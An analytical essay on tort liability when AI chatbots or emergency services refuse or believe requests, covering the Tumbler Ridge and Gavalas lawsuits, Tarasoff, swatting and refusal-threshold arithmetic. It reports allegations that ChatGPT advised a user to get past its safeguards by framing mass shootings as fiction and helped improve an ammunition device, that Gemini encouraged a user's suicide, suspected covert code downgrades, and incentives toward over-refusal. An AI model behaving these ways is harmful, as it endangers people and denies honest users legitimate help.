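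Bambauer's presumption makes sense for a question about history or grammar. It fits less well when a model asks someone about their symptoms and remembers the answers, which books and search engines traditionally didn't do. She accepts that the existing rules may turn out to be too broad, too narrow or both, depending on which comparison a court chooses. In the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she explains that this choice matters so much because, without a duty, a claim fails early even if the claimant could prove everything else.

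Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, has the opposite concern and argues for a wider duty. He describes a "remedial black-hole problem", in which a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, yet the victim has no claim. For example, an AI agent told to keep a business profitable might defraud a stranger. The developer did not intend the fraud, and under the usual rules it has no duty to prevent purely financial loss. He wants courts to allow claims for financial or emotional harm when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. He would also let a jury hear some cases without further evidence of carelessness, including those where a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect.

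These changes would matter most when a model gives weaker help and nobody meant it to, as CrowdStrike suspected of DeepSeek-R1's insecure code. If such code exposed user data on a Uyghur community's website, the community could not easily prove fraud, and its losses might be mainly emotional or financial. Ramakrishnan's proposals would give it a better chance of reaching a jury. They would not be essential after a deliberate covert downgrade, when the user can accuse the company of fraud, and would not help most people who are openly refused, since a person who declines to help a stranger usually commits no wrong.

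Ramakrishnan also argues that courts should judge the developer's conduct and not the model's. If companies had to pay damages whenever a model itself seemed careless, they might train it to refuse anyone who looked suspicious, even where checking users' identities would prevent at least as much misuse. An honest virologist would be worse off being refused than having their identity checked. Ramakrishnan concedes that liability has a serious drawback, because it discourages developers from investigating risks and publishing what they find. For example, if a company measured how often it turned away honest users, those users could use the results as evidence against it in court.

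English judges would probably be more cautious than Ramakrishnan wants. They extend duties of care step by step, by comparing new situations with decided cases. Wong relies on six questions that the UK Supreme Court set out in 2021, which cover a whole negligence claim. A court asks whether the law compensates this kind of harm, which risks the defendant had a duty to guard against, and whether the defendant broke that duty. It then asks whether the breach caused the loss, whether the duty was meant to prevent that kind of loss, and whether it should refuse damages for some other reason, such as the loss being too remote.

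Wong thinks the question about risks will be the hardest for chatbots, and that it will depend heavily on how the company describes its product. If the company sells an "intelligent assistant", users might be entitled to the standard of a human secretary. That would not help the patient who wanted a tapering schedule, because secretaries aren't expected to provide one. A company that advertised its model as a source of medical guidance would have taken on more responsibility. Wong writes about wrong statements, but the rule on omissions would apply to an open refusal, unless the developer had assumed responsibility for the user or had discouraged someone else from helping her.

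The table shows how a court might apply these rules to the three situations, but this analysis is not settled law.

| Situation | Duty | Breach | Causation | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Usually none; stronger if help stops midway and leaves the user worse off | A filter much broader than its purpose requires | Weak if the user could have asked elsewhere | No duty to rescue; good-faith blocking under Section 230 |
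| Partial or reassuring answer | Arguable if the answer was personal and concerned a danger to health | Reassurance that a careful adviser would not have given | User must show that the answer delayed her treatment and made her worse | General information only; advice to see a doctor; free speech |
| Covert downgrade | Strong for physical injury; for financial loss, fraud, contract and deception law fit better | Hiding the fact that the answer was weaker | Difficult without the developer's records | Published disclosure; terms of service; no provable loss |

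## What is owed to people harmed when a malicious request is believed?

Users who are refused help rarely have a claim because the law seldom requires anyone to help them. People hurt by a hoaxer or an attacker often sue whoever believed the lie or failed to warn them, because the person most to blame is dead, penniless or impossible to find.

### Andrew Finch

Swatting, named after police SWAT teams, sometimes begins with a trivial quarrel. In December 2017 Casey Viner of Ohio and Shane Gaskill of Wichita, Kansas, fell out over an online game of Call of Duty with $1.50 at stake. Viner asked Tyler Barriss, a Los Angeles man who had made many hoax calls, to swat Gaskill. Gaskill dared Barriss to go ahead, but the address he had given out was his old one. Andrew Finch, 28, who had nothing to do with the game, lived there with his family.

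On December 28 Barriss phoned Wichita's city hall, where staff transferred him to 911. He said he had shot his father in the head, was holding other relatives at gunpoint and had poured gasoline around the house. Officers surrounded it. When Finch opened the front door, they shouted at him to raise his hands. Within seconds Justin Rapp, an officer across the street, shot him dead. Rapp said he thought Finch was raising a gun, but Finch was unarmed.

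Barriss pleaded guilty to 51 federal charges and received 20 years in prison. The local district attorney did not prosecute Rapp. Finch's family sued Rapp and the city for excessive force. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in *Finch v. Rapp* that a jury could find the shooting unreasonable, so the claim against him could go to trial. The court agreed with the trial judge that the city was not liable. Wichita paid the family $5 million in 2023 to settle the case.

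Finch's family did not face the legal barriers that blocked Carolyn Warren's and Jessica Gonzales's claims, because the police killed Finch themselves, while in the earlier cases they had failed to stop someone else. It did not matter that Finch had never called the police or been promised anything by them.

Believing the hoax was also not a complete defense. A dispatcher who hears that a man has killed his father and is threatening more people can't wait for proof before sending officers. But a call can justify sending officers without justifying force, and this one justified only going to the house. Rapp still had to judge whether the man in the doorway was dangerous, and the lawsuit was about that judgment.

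### When a therapist must protect a stranger

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist he intended to kill a young woman. The clinicians decided he should be confined and told the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family before he killed her about two months later.

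Tatiana Tarasoff's parents seemed to have no claim under the usual rule on omissions, because her killer's therapists had neither harmed her nor promised her anything. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception based on the therapists' relationship with the killer, their patient Prosenjit Poddar. If a therapist decides, or by professional standards should decide, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the person, telling the police or taking some other step. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," and accepted that therapists would sometimes have to breach a patient's confidence.

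The judges decided only that Tarasoff's parents could bring the claim against Poddar's therapists. They did not find that the therapists had been careless, and the case later settled. The judges also held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no duty, because the police had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit it, and four that have not recognized such a duty in any form. In states that only permit it, the law protects a therapist who reports a threat but gives a victim little basis to sue one who stays silent. California now protects therapists from liability unless a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can then satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify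 both the victim and the police.

A victim can be identifiable without being named. Lior writes that Poddar had identified Tarasoff by name, but according to the court's opinion, Poddar had described an unnamed woman whom the therapist could readily have identified. California's judges limited the duty to warn in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A boy in custody had said that if released he would kill a young child in his neighborhood. The county released him to his mother without warning anyone, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because the boy had threatened a large group of people rather than any particular child.

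A federal court in Nebraska took a broader view the same year, in *Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck*. A former psychiatric patient had fired a shotgun into a crowded Omaha nightclub. The court allowed a claim over his treatment to proceed even though nobody could have identified the victims in advance. It was enough that the danger to a group of people was foreseeable. The narrower California rule is easier for therapists to follow because they know whom to call, but it offers no protection to the victims of someone who intends to shoot strangers.

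English judges have been closer to California's position. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), a psychiatric patient had murdered a four-year-old girl. Her mother sued, alleging that he had told hospital staff a child would be murdered after his discharge. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the hospital could not have identified the girl as the person at risk.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

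On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. The company banned the account but decided not to tell the police. It said the conversations did not meet its reporting threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

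OpenAI disputes much of the plaintiffs' account of what happened between the flag and the decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the company's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence "against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The plaintiffs say the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved and denied that public relations had influenced the decision. No court has decided between the two accounts.

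Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in a California federal court in April, and thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September. British Columbia's government also announced a suit on September 21, according to *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (Mall, 2026). The victims claim that OpenAI negligently failed to report Van Rootselaar and that it aided and abetted her.

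The failure to report was an omission, so the plaintiffs need something like *Tarasoff* to establish that it breached a duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. Even if the court treated OpenAI like a therapist, California's narrow rule would be an obstacle, because in the allegation about "real people" the plaintiffs don't claim that she had named a person or a school. The Nebraska court's approach would suit the families much better.

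The claim about aiding her concerns what ChatGPT did. *Mother Jones*, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction or hypotheticals. It also reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and suggested improvements. If the report is accurate, ChatGPT treated a malicious request as genuine and helped with it. That would be a more conventional basis for negligence than silence, because the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI had increased the danger.

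Proving that OpenAI aided and abetted her would be harder. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under federal terrorism law, the U.S. Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an attack merely by letting a terrorist group's supporters use services open to everyone. The families could reply that a chatbot that writes advice for one user does much more than host her posts. They would still have to show what OpenAI knew, and an automated answer is weak evidence that anyone at the company knew her plans.

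OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they do not show what ChatGPT told her when it did answer. They also make it harder to argue that she hid her intentions well.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. On December 3 she ruled only on public access to the chat logs, refusing to keep them entirely secret and allowing only narrow redactions. OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Canadian judges might not be more generous to the families. In *Childs v. Desormeaux*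 (2006), Canada's Supreme Court held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to people injured by a guest who drove home drunk.

The families could have trouble proving causation in any court. They would have to show that a report to police in June 2025 would probably have prevented the shooting the following February. The police might have questioned her and left, as the campus police did with Poddar.

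### Gavalas and the states' lawsuits

Joel Gavalas sued Google on March 4, 2026, after his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, killed himself. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew Jonathan into a romantic relationship and a series of delusions. According to O'Brien (2026), he also alleges that Gemini sent Jonathan to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport and later encouraged his suicide. Lior highlights the allegation that Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but the company never restricted it. Google says that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

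How much the number of flags counts against Google depends on what its staff saw. An automatic flag for sensitive content could mean anything from a sad conversation to a plan for an attack. If no employee read the flagged conversations, Google knew much less about Gavalas than OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar. Gavalas's father would then have to argue that the company should have read them.

*Tarasoff* also fits suicide less well than murder. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents that she might kill herself, though a psychiatrist can still be liable to a patient for careless treatment. Jonathan's father also claims that Gemini was a defective product and that its messages harmed his son, so his case does not depend on a duty to warn. Those claims resemble those in *Garcia*, in which Judge Conway found a duty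 based on the risk the companies had created. No trial has tested his allegations or Google's response.

State attorneys general do not have to prove a duty of care to any particular victim. Florida filed the first state suit against OpenAI, for consumer deception, in June 2026. Eight more attorneys general sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, by Tech Policy Press (2026), reports their allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. The suits are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

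Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. In a woman's separate civil suit over the shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Should *Tarasoff* apply to AI developers?

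Lior argues that courts should recognize a limited duty to warn or protect. Like a therapist, a developer may know more about a dangerous user than anyone else does, but it owes weaker duties of confidentiality, so a warning would conflict less with its other obligations. She thinks the Tumbler Ridge case is relatively straightforward because a classifier flagged the conversations and people then reviewed them. She adds that a negligence claim would let courts examine how a company responded to warning signs without first deciding whether its chatbot was a defective product.

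Lior's point about confidentiality is weaker than it looks. The law may protect chatbot conversations less than therapy, but that legal gap is a poor reason to give them less protection. People still tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, perhaps partly because they expect nobody to read them. Lior acknowledges that a broad duty could lead to surveillance. If a government required companies to search private conversations on its behalf, users might object that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

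A more basic difficulty is predicting violence, which trained therapists struggle to do even with patients they have met many times. A moderator at an AI company sees only text, and often can't tell whether the writer is a novelist, a frightened teenager or a person in a temper. The moderator can't observe the writer's manner or ask a relative what is going on. Lior accepts that reports to the police could include many false positives, because companies have millions of users and violent talk is common online.

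A false report to the police can be much worse than a refusal. If a company reports that someone is planning a shooting, armed officers may go to that person's home expecting a gunman, much as they went to Finch's. A hoaxer could type threats into a chatbot while posing as the victim and let the developer alert the police. The lawsuits include no such case, but this would be an obvious method for swatters if companies reported every threat. Lior's suggestion of an emergency contact would avoid this danger for some users at risk of suicide, but it would be less suitable if the contact was the person the user had threatened.

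If the duty begins when a company knows about a danger, companies might also respond by reading less of what users write, so that they have less to report. Lior believes courts would reject willful blindness, and *Tarasoff* already covers dangers that a therapist should have recognized. But that standard works for therapists because their profession has accepted ways of assessing patients. AI developers have no equally settled practice, so a court would first have to decide how closely they should watch their users.

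Some evidence suggests that a duty to warn can backfire. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in states with different versions of the rule and estimated that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5%. One possible reason is that therapists avoid dangerous patients or that patients stop confiding in their therapists. Other differences between the states may explain part of the result, and chatbot users may not react as patients do. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a stricter duty always saves lives.

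A narrow version of the duty could meet several of these objections. It might apply only after a trained person had reviewed a conversation and concluded that the user posed a serious and credible danger to other people. The families say this happened at OpenAI in June 2025. OpenAI's current policy partly matches this duty, since the company says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But requiring the risk to be imminent might have excluded Van Rootselaar, who attacked eight months after the flag. A narrow duty would also give companies a reason to send fewer conversations to reviewers, unless a law required them to review the most serious flags.

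### An uneven risk of being sued

When a chatbot user kills someone, the police investigate, journalists look for the chat logs, and grieving families can find lawyers. The loss is undeniable, even if its cause is disputed. An honest user who is refused usually has trouble proving both a duty and a loss, and may not think of suing. Before the new Tumbler Ridge complaints in September, Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. There is no known comparable group of lawsuits by users who were wrongly refused.

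The risk of being sued gives developers a financial reason to refuse in doubtful cases. A company that answers a murderer's question about poisons may face a claim for millions of dollars, while one that refuses an honest toxicologist may lose a subscription. A company that considered only these two costs would turn away many toxicologists to stop one murderer, even if the answer would have added little to what the murderer could find elsewhere.

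Emergency services do not face quite the same imbalance. Believing a caller exposes them to legal risk mostly when the response involves force. Wichita paid after its police believed a hoax, but a service that sends an ambulance to a prankster rarely injures anyone and mainly loses time and money.

It is much less clear that lawsuits have made AI models refuse more. After the first Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and changed how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. The timing suggests that the suits played a part, but the company was also under pressure from the public and the Canadian authorities, and its staff may have wanted to prevent another shooting. When Anthropic explained the wide safety margins on Fable 5, it cited catastrophic misuse, not lawsuits. US export controls then led it to widen one of those margins, so regulation can make models refuse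 more without any claim for damages.

In its motion, OpenAI defended itself by citing the 1,800 refusals, which shows that a record of refusing has some value in court. A count of the honest people ChatGPT had helped would not have answered the families' claims. OpenAI's lawyers now have a reason to want records of refusals, though this does not prove that the company trained its models with future lawsuits in mind.

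Stronger evidence comes from other fields. In a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, David Studdert and colleagues (2005) found that 93% reported practicing defensive medicine. Some ordered unnecessary tests, and 42% said they had restricted their practice, for example by avoiding risky procedures or complicated patients. These figures may be too high, because doctors who resent malpractice suits may exaggerate their effects.

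Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, is a closer comparison because it also served the general public. In 2018 Congress removed some of the protection websites had from liability for sex trafficking. Within days Craigslist closed its American personals section, explaining that "any tool or service can be misused". Most people who placed those advertisements were presumably not traffickers, but closing a section that earned Craigslist little was cheaper than trying to identify those who were.

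AI developers have more to lose by refusing, because their customers pay for answers and can easily switch to a competitor. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter after researchers and users showed how many harmless questions it caught. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar complained about the newer version of ChatGPT, said she would use another AI tool, and then cut her use by more than 90%. Honest users can leave for the same reason. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to limit refusals more on popular subjects, such as ordinary health questions, than in small fields like toxicology, where a developer loses few customers by being too strict.

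A direct test would compare how often models refused the same harmless requests before and after major lawsuits, and account for new regulations and other changes to the models. No published study appears to have done this, so the claim that liability is making AI models more suspicious remains an inference from incentives and from what doctors and websites have done.

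## How sure should a service be before it withholds help?

An AI developer has to estimate how likely a request is to be malicious, and how much harm would come from refusing an honest user or helping a malicious one. If it worried only about lawsuits, it would turn away too many honest toxicologists, and if it ignored misuse, it would sometimes help a murderer. Emergency dispatchers face the same problem and usually have only a few seconds to decide.

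### Why most flagged requests can be innocent

Suppose an AI model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It therefore flags 95 malicious requests and 999 genuine ones. Only about 9% of the flagged requests are malicious, although the classifier sorts 99% of all requests correctly.

This happens because malicious requests are so rare. The share of requests that really are malicious is called the base rate, and the same classifier gives very different results at different base rates.

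| Malicious requests per 100,000 | Malicious requests flagged | Genuine requests flagged | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |

A developer can therefore truthfully report a low error rate while most of the people it flags are innocent. Catching the last five malicious requests in the original example would barely change the 9% figure, but cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

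### The threshold for refusing

Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, W the cost of refusing a genuine user, and G the harm that helping a malicious user adds. A refusal does damage only if the request was genuine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Helping does damage only if the request was malicious, so its expected cost is p × G. Refusing is better when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

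p > W / (W + G)

If helping an attacker is as bad as refusing an honest user, the threshold for withholding help is a 50% chance that the user is an attacker. If helping an attacker is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

Doctors use the same reasoning when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set it out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold for treatment as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. If refusal is the treatment and malice is the disease, B corresponds to G and H to W, so the two formulas are identical.

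G includes only harm that the help makes possible. Suppose an attack would cost its victims $10 million, and an AI model's answer would raise the attacker's chance of success from 3% to 4%. G is then 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, because the attacker already had a 3% chance without the answer. If the same information is in any textbook, G is close to zero however terrible the attack would be. A similar discount applies to W if the user can easily get the answer elsewhere, as the researchers who asked about saponin did.

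Some invented figures show how much the threshold can vary. Suppose that ignoring a real emergency call costs $1 million on average, and that sending an ambulance to a hoax costs $5,000, including the risk that another patient has to wait. The service should then stay away only if it is more than 99.5% sure the call is a hoax. If the call has a 5% chance of being real, the expected cost is $50,000 for ignoring it and $4,750 for going. The answer could change if the service had only one ambulance left and another patient probably needed it, because a wasted trip would cost more. At a 5% chance, going stops being worthwhile once a wasted trip costs more than about $52,600.

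Now suppose that refusing an honest AI user costs $100 in lost time, and helping a malicious one adds $100,000 of harm. Refusal is then justified when the probability that a request is malicious exceeds about 0.1%, and for flagged requests it is 9%. Refusing all 1,094 flagged requests costs honest users $99,900 and prevents $9.5 million of harm. On these invented figures, refusal is justified even though more than nine in ten refused requests are genuine.

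The classifier also makes it reasonable to answer the 98,906 requests it does not flag, because only five of them, or about 0.005%, are malicious. Without a classifier, the developer would lose about $10 million whether it answered every request or none.

These results depend heavily on G. If an answer would add less than about $1,050 of harm, refusing the flagged requests would do more damage than answering them. Anthropic's statement that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 matters a great deal here because, if true, it means an answer from Fable 5 would add less harm.

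### Judge Hand's formula

American lawyers know a similar formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (Hand, 1947), a case about a sunken barge. The *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York harbor in January 1944 and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had left 21 hours before it broke loose. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the bargee's absence should reduce what the barge's owner could recover.

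Hand reasoned that the care an owner must take depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is careless if B is less than P × L. The harbor was crowded with wartime traffic, so he thought it fair to expect a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Under Hand's formula, a dispatcher who disbelieves a caller is careless if B is less than P × L. P is the chance that the call was real (1 − p), and L is the loss from going without help (W). B is the expected harm of sending help, which is the chance of a hoax (p) multiplied by the harm of falling for it (G). The dispatcher is therefore careless if p × G is less than (1 − p) × W, which is the same threshold as before. The formula also applies to smaller precautions. A dispatcher with good reason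 not to send an ambulance may still be careless if she does not make a phone call that takes almost no effort.

Hand's formula tests only whether someone was careless. The Kansas dispatcher who hung up on Cason Bahr was very probably careless by that test, but her county won the lawsuit because it owed him no duty of care.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Hand himself wrote in *Conway v. O'Brien* (Hand, 1940) that weighing these factors involves a "choice between incommensurables", which he thought was why the law leaves the decision to juries. The case was about a driver who cut a corner, and the Supreme Court later reversed Hand's ruling that the driver's carelessness was too minor to count as gross negligence. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (Hand, 1949), he wrote that statistics on the probability of an injury are never available. He called such equations "illusory", useful at most for showing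 which factor matters in a particular case.

In *Moisan* that factor was probability, because Hand thought gross negligence differed from ordinary negligence in imposing a higher risk. This matters for dispatchers, who often lose immunity only for gross negligence. On Hand's view, ignoring a call that is probably real is much worse than ignoring one with a 2% chance of being real, even if both callers die.

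Some of the statistics Hand lacked now exist. Cities count false alarms and developers count flags, but developers rarely learn which flagged users meant harm. Testing a classifier on sample prompts measures how well it sorts those prompts, not how many attackers use the service. A developer should therefore check whether its decision would change if its estimate of the base rate were far off. With a threshold of 0.1%, it would refuse flagged requests in every row of the table above, but with a threshold of 5%, it would answer them in the first row and refuse them in the other two.

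Catastrophes are even harder to price. If a company estimates G at $100 billion and W at $100, the threshold is one in a billion, which would justify refusing almost anyone who mentions a virus. A small chance of an enormous disaster deserves serious weight, but a number that can justify any refusal needs good evidence, especially when the company that chose it does not bear the harm of refusing.

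Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, rejects the formula as an account of negligence law. He counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned this kind of test, and argues that Hand never used it to decide whether anyone was negligent. That claim is debatable, because in the barge case Hand applied the factors to the harbor before ruling against the owner. Wright's more important objection is that adding up gains and losses ignores who puts whom at risk, and for whose benefit. He points out that most people think it unjust to endanger others for personal gain, even if the gain exceeds the expected harm.

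In the AI example, honest users lose $99,900 to make other people safer, though they did nothing to create the danger. Wright's objection gives the developer a reason to refuse as little as it can, but it does not make refusal wrong, because an attacker's victims are also innocent and stand to lose far more.

The burden is especially unfair when it keeps falling on the same people. Toxicologists use suspicious-looking words every day, so the 999 false flags might fall on 50 people about 20 times each, whereas with random errors each user would lose only an occasional answer. The formula gives the same total in either case, 999 losses of $100, although someone who loses 20 answers may have to stop using the model for work.

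Repeated flags can also mislead the developer. In the example, one flag raises the chance of malice from 0.1% to about 9%. A second flag would raise it to about 90% if it were independent of the first. But if the classifier flags a toxicologist twice because she works with toxins, the second flag adds almost no evidence. A developer that treats each flag as new evidence will become increasingly confident that she is dangerous.

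### When to check first

A service that doubts a request can often check it before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for the probability of disease, for doctors who can order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and test first in between.

Suppose a dispatcher thinks a less urgent call is 90% likely to be a hoax. In this invented example, ignoring a real call costs $100,000 and sending help to a hoax costs $5,000, so the expected cost is $10,000 if she ignores the call and $4,500 if she sends help. She could instead call back, which takes $50 of staff time and costs a genuine caller $2,000 through delay. If calling back exposes 80% of hoaxers and wrongly rules out 1% of genuine callers, its expected cost is $1,250. On these figures, she should call back whenever the chance that the call is real is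 between about 1% and 56%.

A callback is much less useful if genuine callers often can't answer. If more than about a third of them could not, the dispatcher would do better to send help immediately. The busy signal and answering machine in *Cummins* were weak evidence of a hoax, since a man having a heart attack may not pick up the phone. When an ambulance is available, the dispatcher can send it first, call while it is on the way, and turn it around if the caller admits to a prank.

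A check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe an exercise test for a patient who probably has heart disease. The probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal result and still 76% after a normal one, so many doctors would skip the test.

### Doubtful and silent calls

British fire services train staff to question suspicious callers. South Wales Fire and Rescue Service (2020) tells its staff to challenge the caller robustly and offer a chance to end the call before saying they will pass the call to the police. This is a clever test because hoaxers have a reason to hang up that people in burning houses don't. But a frightened child might hang up too, and genuine callers often struggle to explain themselves. *Supporting Callers' Needs in Crisis* (Zhang, Bhadani and colleagues, 2026) reports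 a survey of 253 Americans who had called 911 about medical emergencies, of whom 78 had found it hard to describe the emergency and 45 had faced a language barrier. Most respondents were fluent in English and had degrees, so these problems are probably more common among callers in general.

London Fire Brigade (2013) reported that hoax calls fell from 13,169 in 2006/7 to 7,013 in 2012/13, and that its staff were by then trained to challenge callers. Hoaxes that brought out a fire engine fell from 3,403 to 1,726, but these were about a quarter of all hoaxes in both years, so the figures do not show that staff became better at recognizing them. People may have made fewer hoax calls as phone boxes fell out of use.

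In another year, staff challenged 2,346 calls and did not send an engine, according to Fire Safety Matters' *LFB saves money challenging calls*. They sent engines to 1,163 malicious calls at a notional cost of £424,644, or about £365 each. That is small compared with the harm of missing a house fire, so the brigade should need strong evidence before it stays away. We can't judge the policy without knowing how many of the unattended calls were real. London Fire Brigade (2023) sorts unattended calls by type, including 2,058 about automatic fire alarms in 2022, but these categories don't show how many were real.

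The Great Yarmouth Mercury reported that operators at Norfolk's fire service give a suspected hoaxer one warning, and can then have the phone permanently disabled within hours. Disabling a phone requires much stronger proof than not sending one engine, because it may also stop the phone's owner from reporting a real fire later.

Silent calls are harder to check. EENA's *Emergency Silent, Hang-Up and Abandoned 112 Calls* (2020), guidance from a European association for emergency services, says the vast majority are not genuine emergencies. But some callers are deaf, unconscious or hiding from an attacker. Calling back is useless if the caller is unconscious, and it could reveal a caller who is hiding. EENA recommends letting people contact emergency services by text and keeping a record of earlier calls from the same phone so staff can look for patterns.

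Britain uses a system called Silent Solution for silent 999 calls from cell phones. According to Abertay University's *Police Silent Solution*, a recording asks the caller to press 55. If the caller presses it, they are put through to the police, who ask yes or no questions. Otherwise, the call ends. Operators do not use the system for landlines, because people are less likely to dial 999 by accident on them. This is a sound reason, since it makes silence on a landline stronger evidence of trouble.

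NPCC's *Police should review and improve the information given about Silent Solutions* (2016), a statement from Britain's police chiefs, reports that Silent Solutions and similar processes filtered out 750,000 calls in October 2016, or about 24,000 a day. Operators passed on about 60,000 other calls in which nobody had asked for help but background noise or something else seemed suspicious.

Pressing two keys is easy, but callers have to know about the system, and Kerry Power did not. According to *Make Yourself Heard*, a campaign page by the police watchdog (the IOPC), she believed that the police had her number and would come if she made a silent call. Her partner murdered her. The watchdog found that the local force had not followed the guidance on silent calls, and later ran a campaign to explain the system. A service that relies on a check like this has to tell people about it before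 they need it.

### Alarms that need a witness

Police have much better data on burglar alarms than on hoax calls. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that 94–99% of the alarms American police respond to are false. Faulty equipment and user mistakes cause most of them. In one British study, insects set off 30% of alarms and pets another 10%.

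In December 2000, Salt Lake City adopted "verified response", under which police do not go to a burglar alarm until someone has confirmed signs of a break-in. A private guard usually checks first, for about $35, while a police visit cost the city about $60. The Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* justifies the policy on the grounds that a traditional alarm "can only detect motion – not criminal intent". Similarly, an AI classifier can recognize a dangerous subject much more easily than a dangerous purpose.

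Police in Salt Lake City responded to 9,439 alarms in 2000 and 898 in 2001. By 2002 their average response time to the most urgent calls had fallen from about 12 minutes to five and a half, although the city had fewer patrol officers. Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with a weighted average of cities that had kept their alarm policy. They estimated that verified response was associated with 87% fewer police responses to alarms and 26% fewer burglaries. They do not claim that the policy caused these changes. That average poorly matched Salt Lake City's alarm figures from before the change, and road improvements may also have helped police travel faster.

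The city's police recorded 64 valid alarms in 2000 but only five in 2001, and the data don't show why. Officers may have missed some burglaries they would previously have caught, or they may have recorded guards' reports in a different category.

Results elsewhere varied. Two years after adopting the policy, Milwaukee had 97% fewer false alarms, but Broomfield, Colorado, had only 7% fewer. Broomfield rarely fined anyone and let officers answer unverified alarms when they were not busy. A trade column, SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, argued that after five years Salt Lake City's crime rate was no lower. It instead recommended measures such as alarm registration, higher fines, better alarm panels and having alarm companies phone the owner on more than one number before calling the police. According to the column, such measures together had cut false alarms by up to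 70% in some cities. The alarm industry had a financial interest in keeping police responses, but phoning first makes sense because a call is cheaper than a guard's visit.

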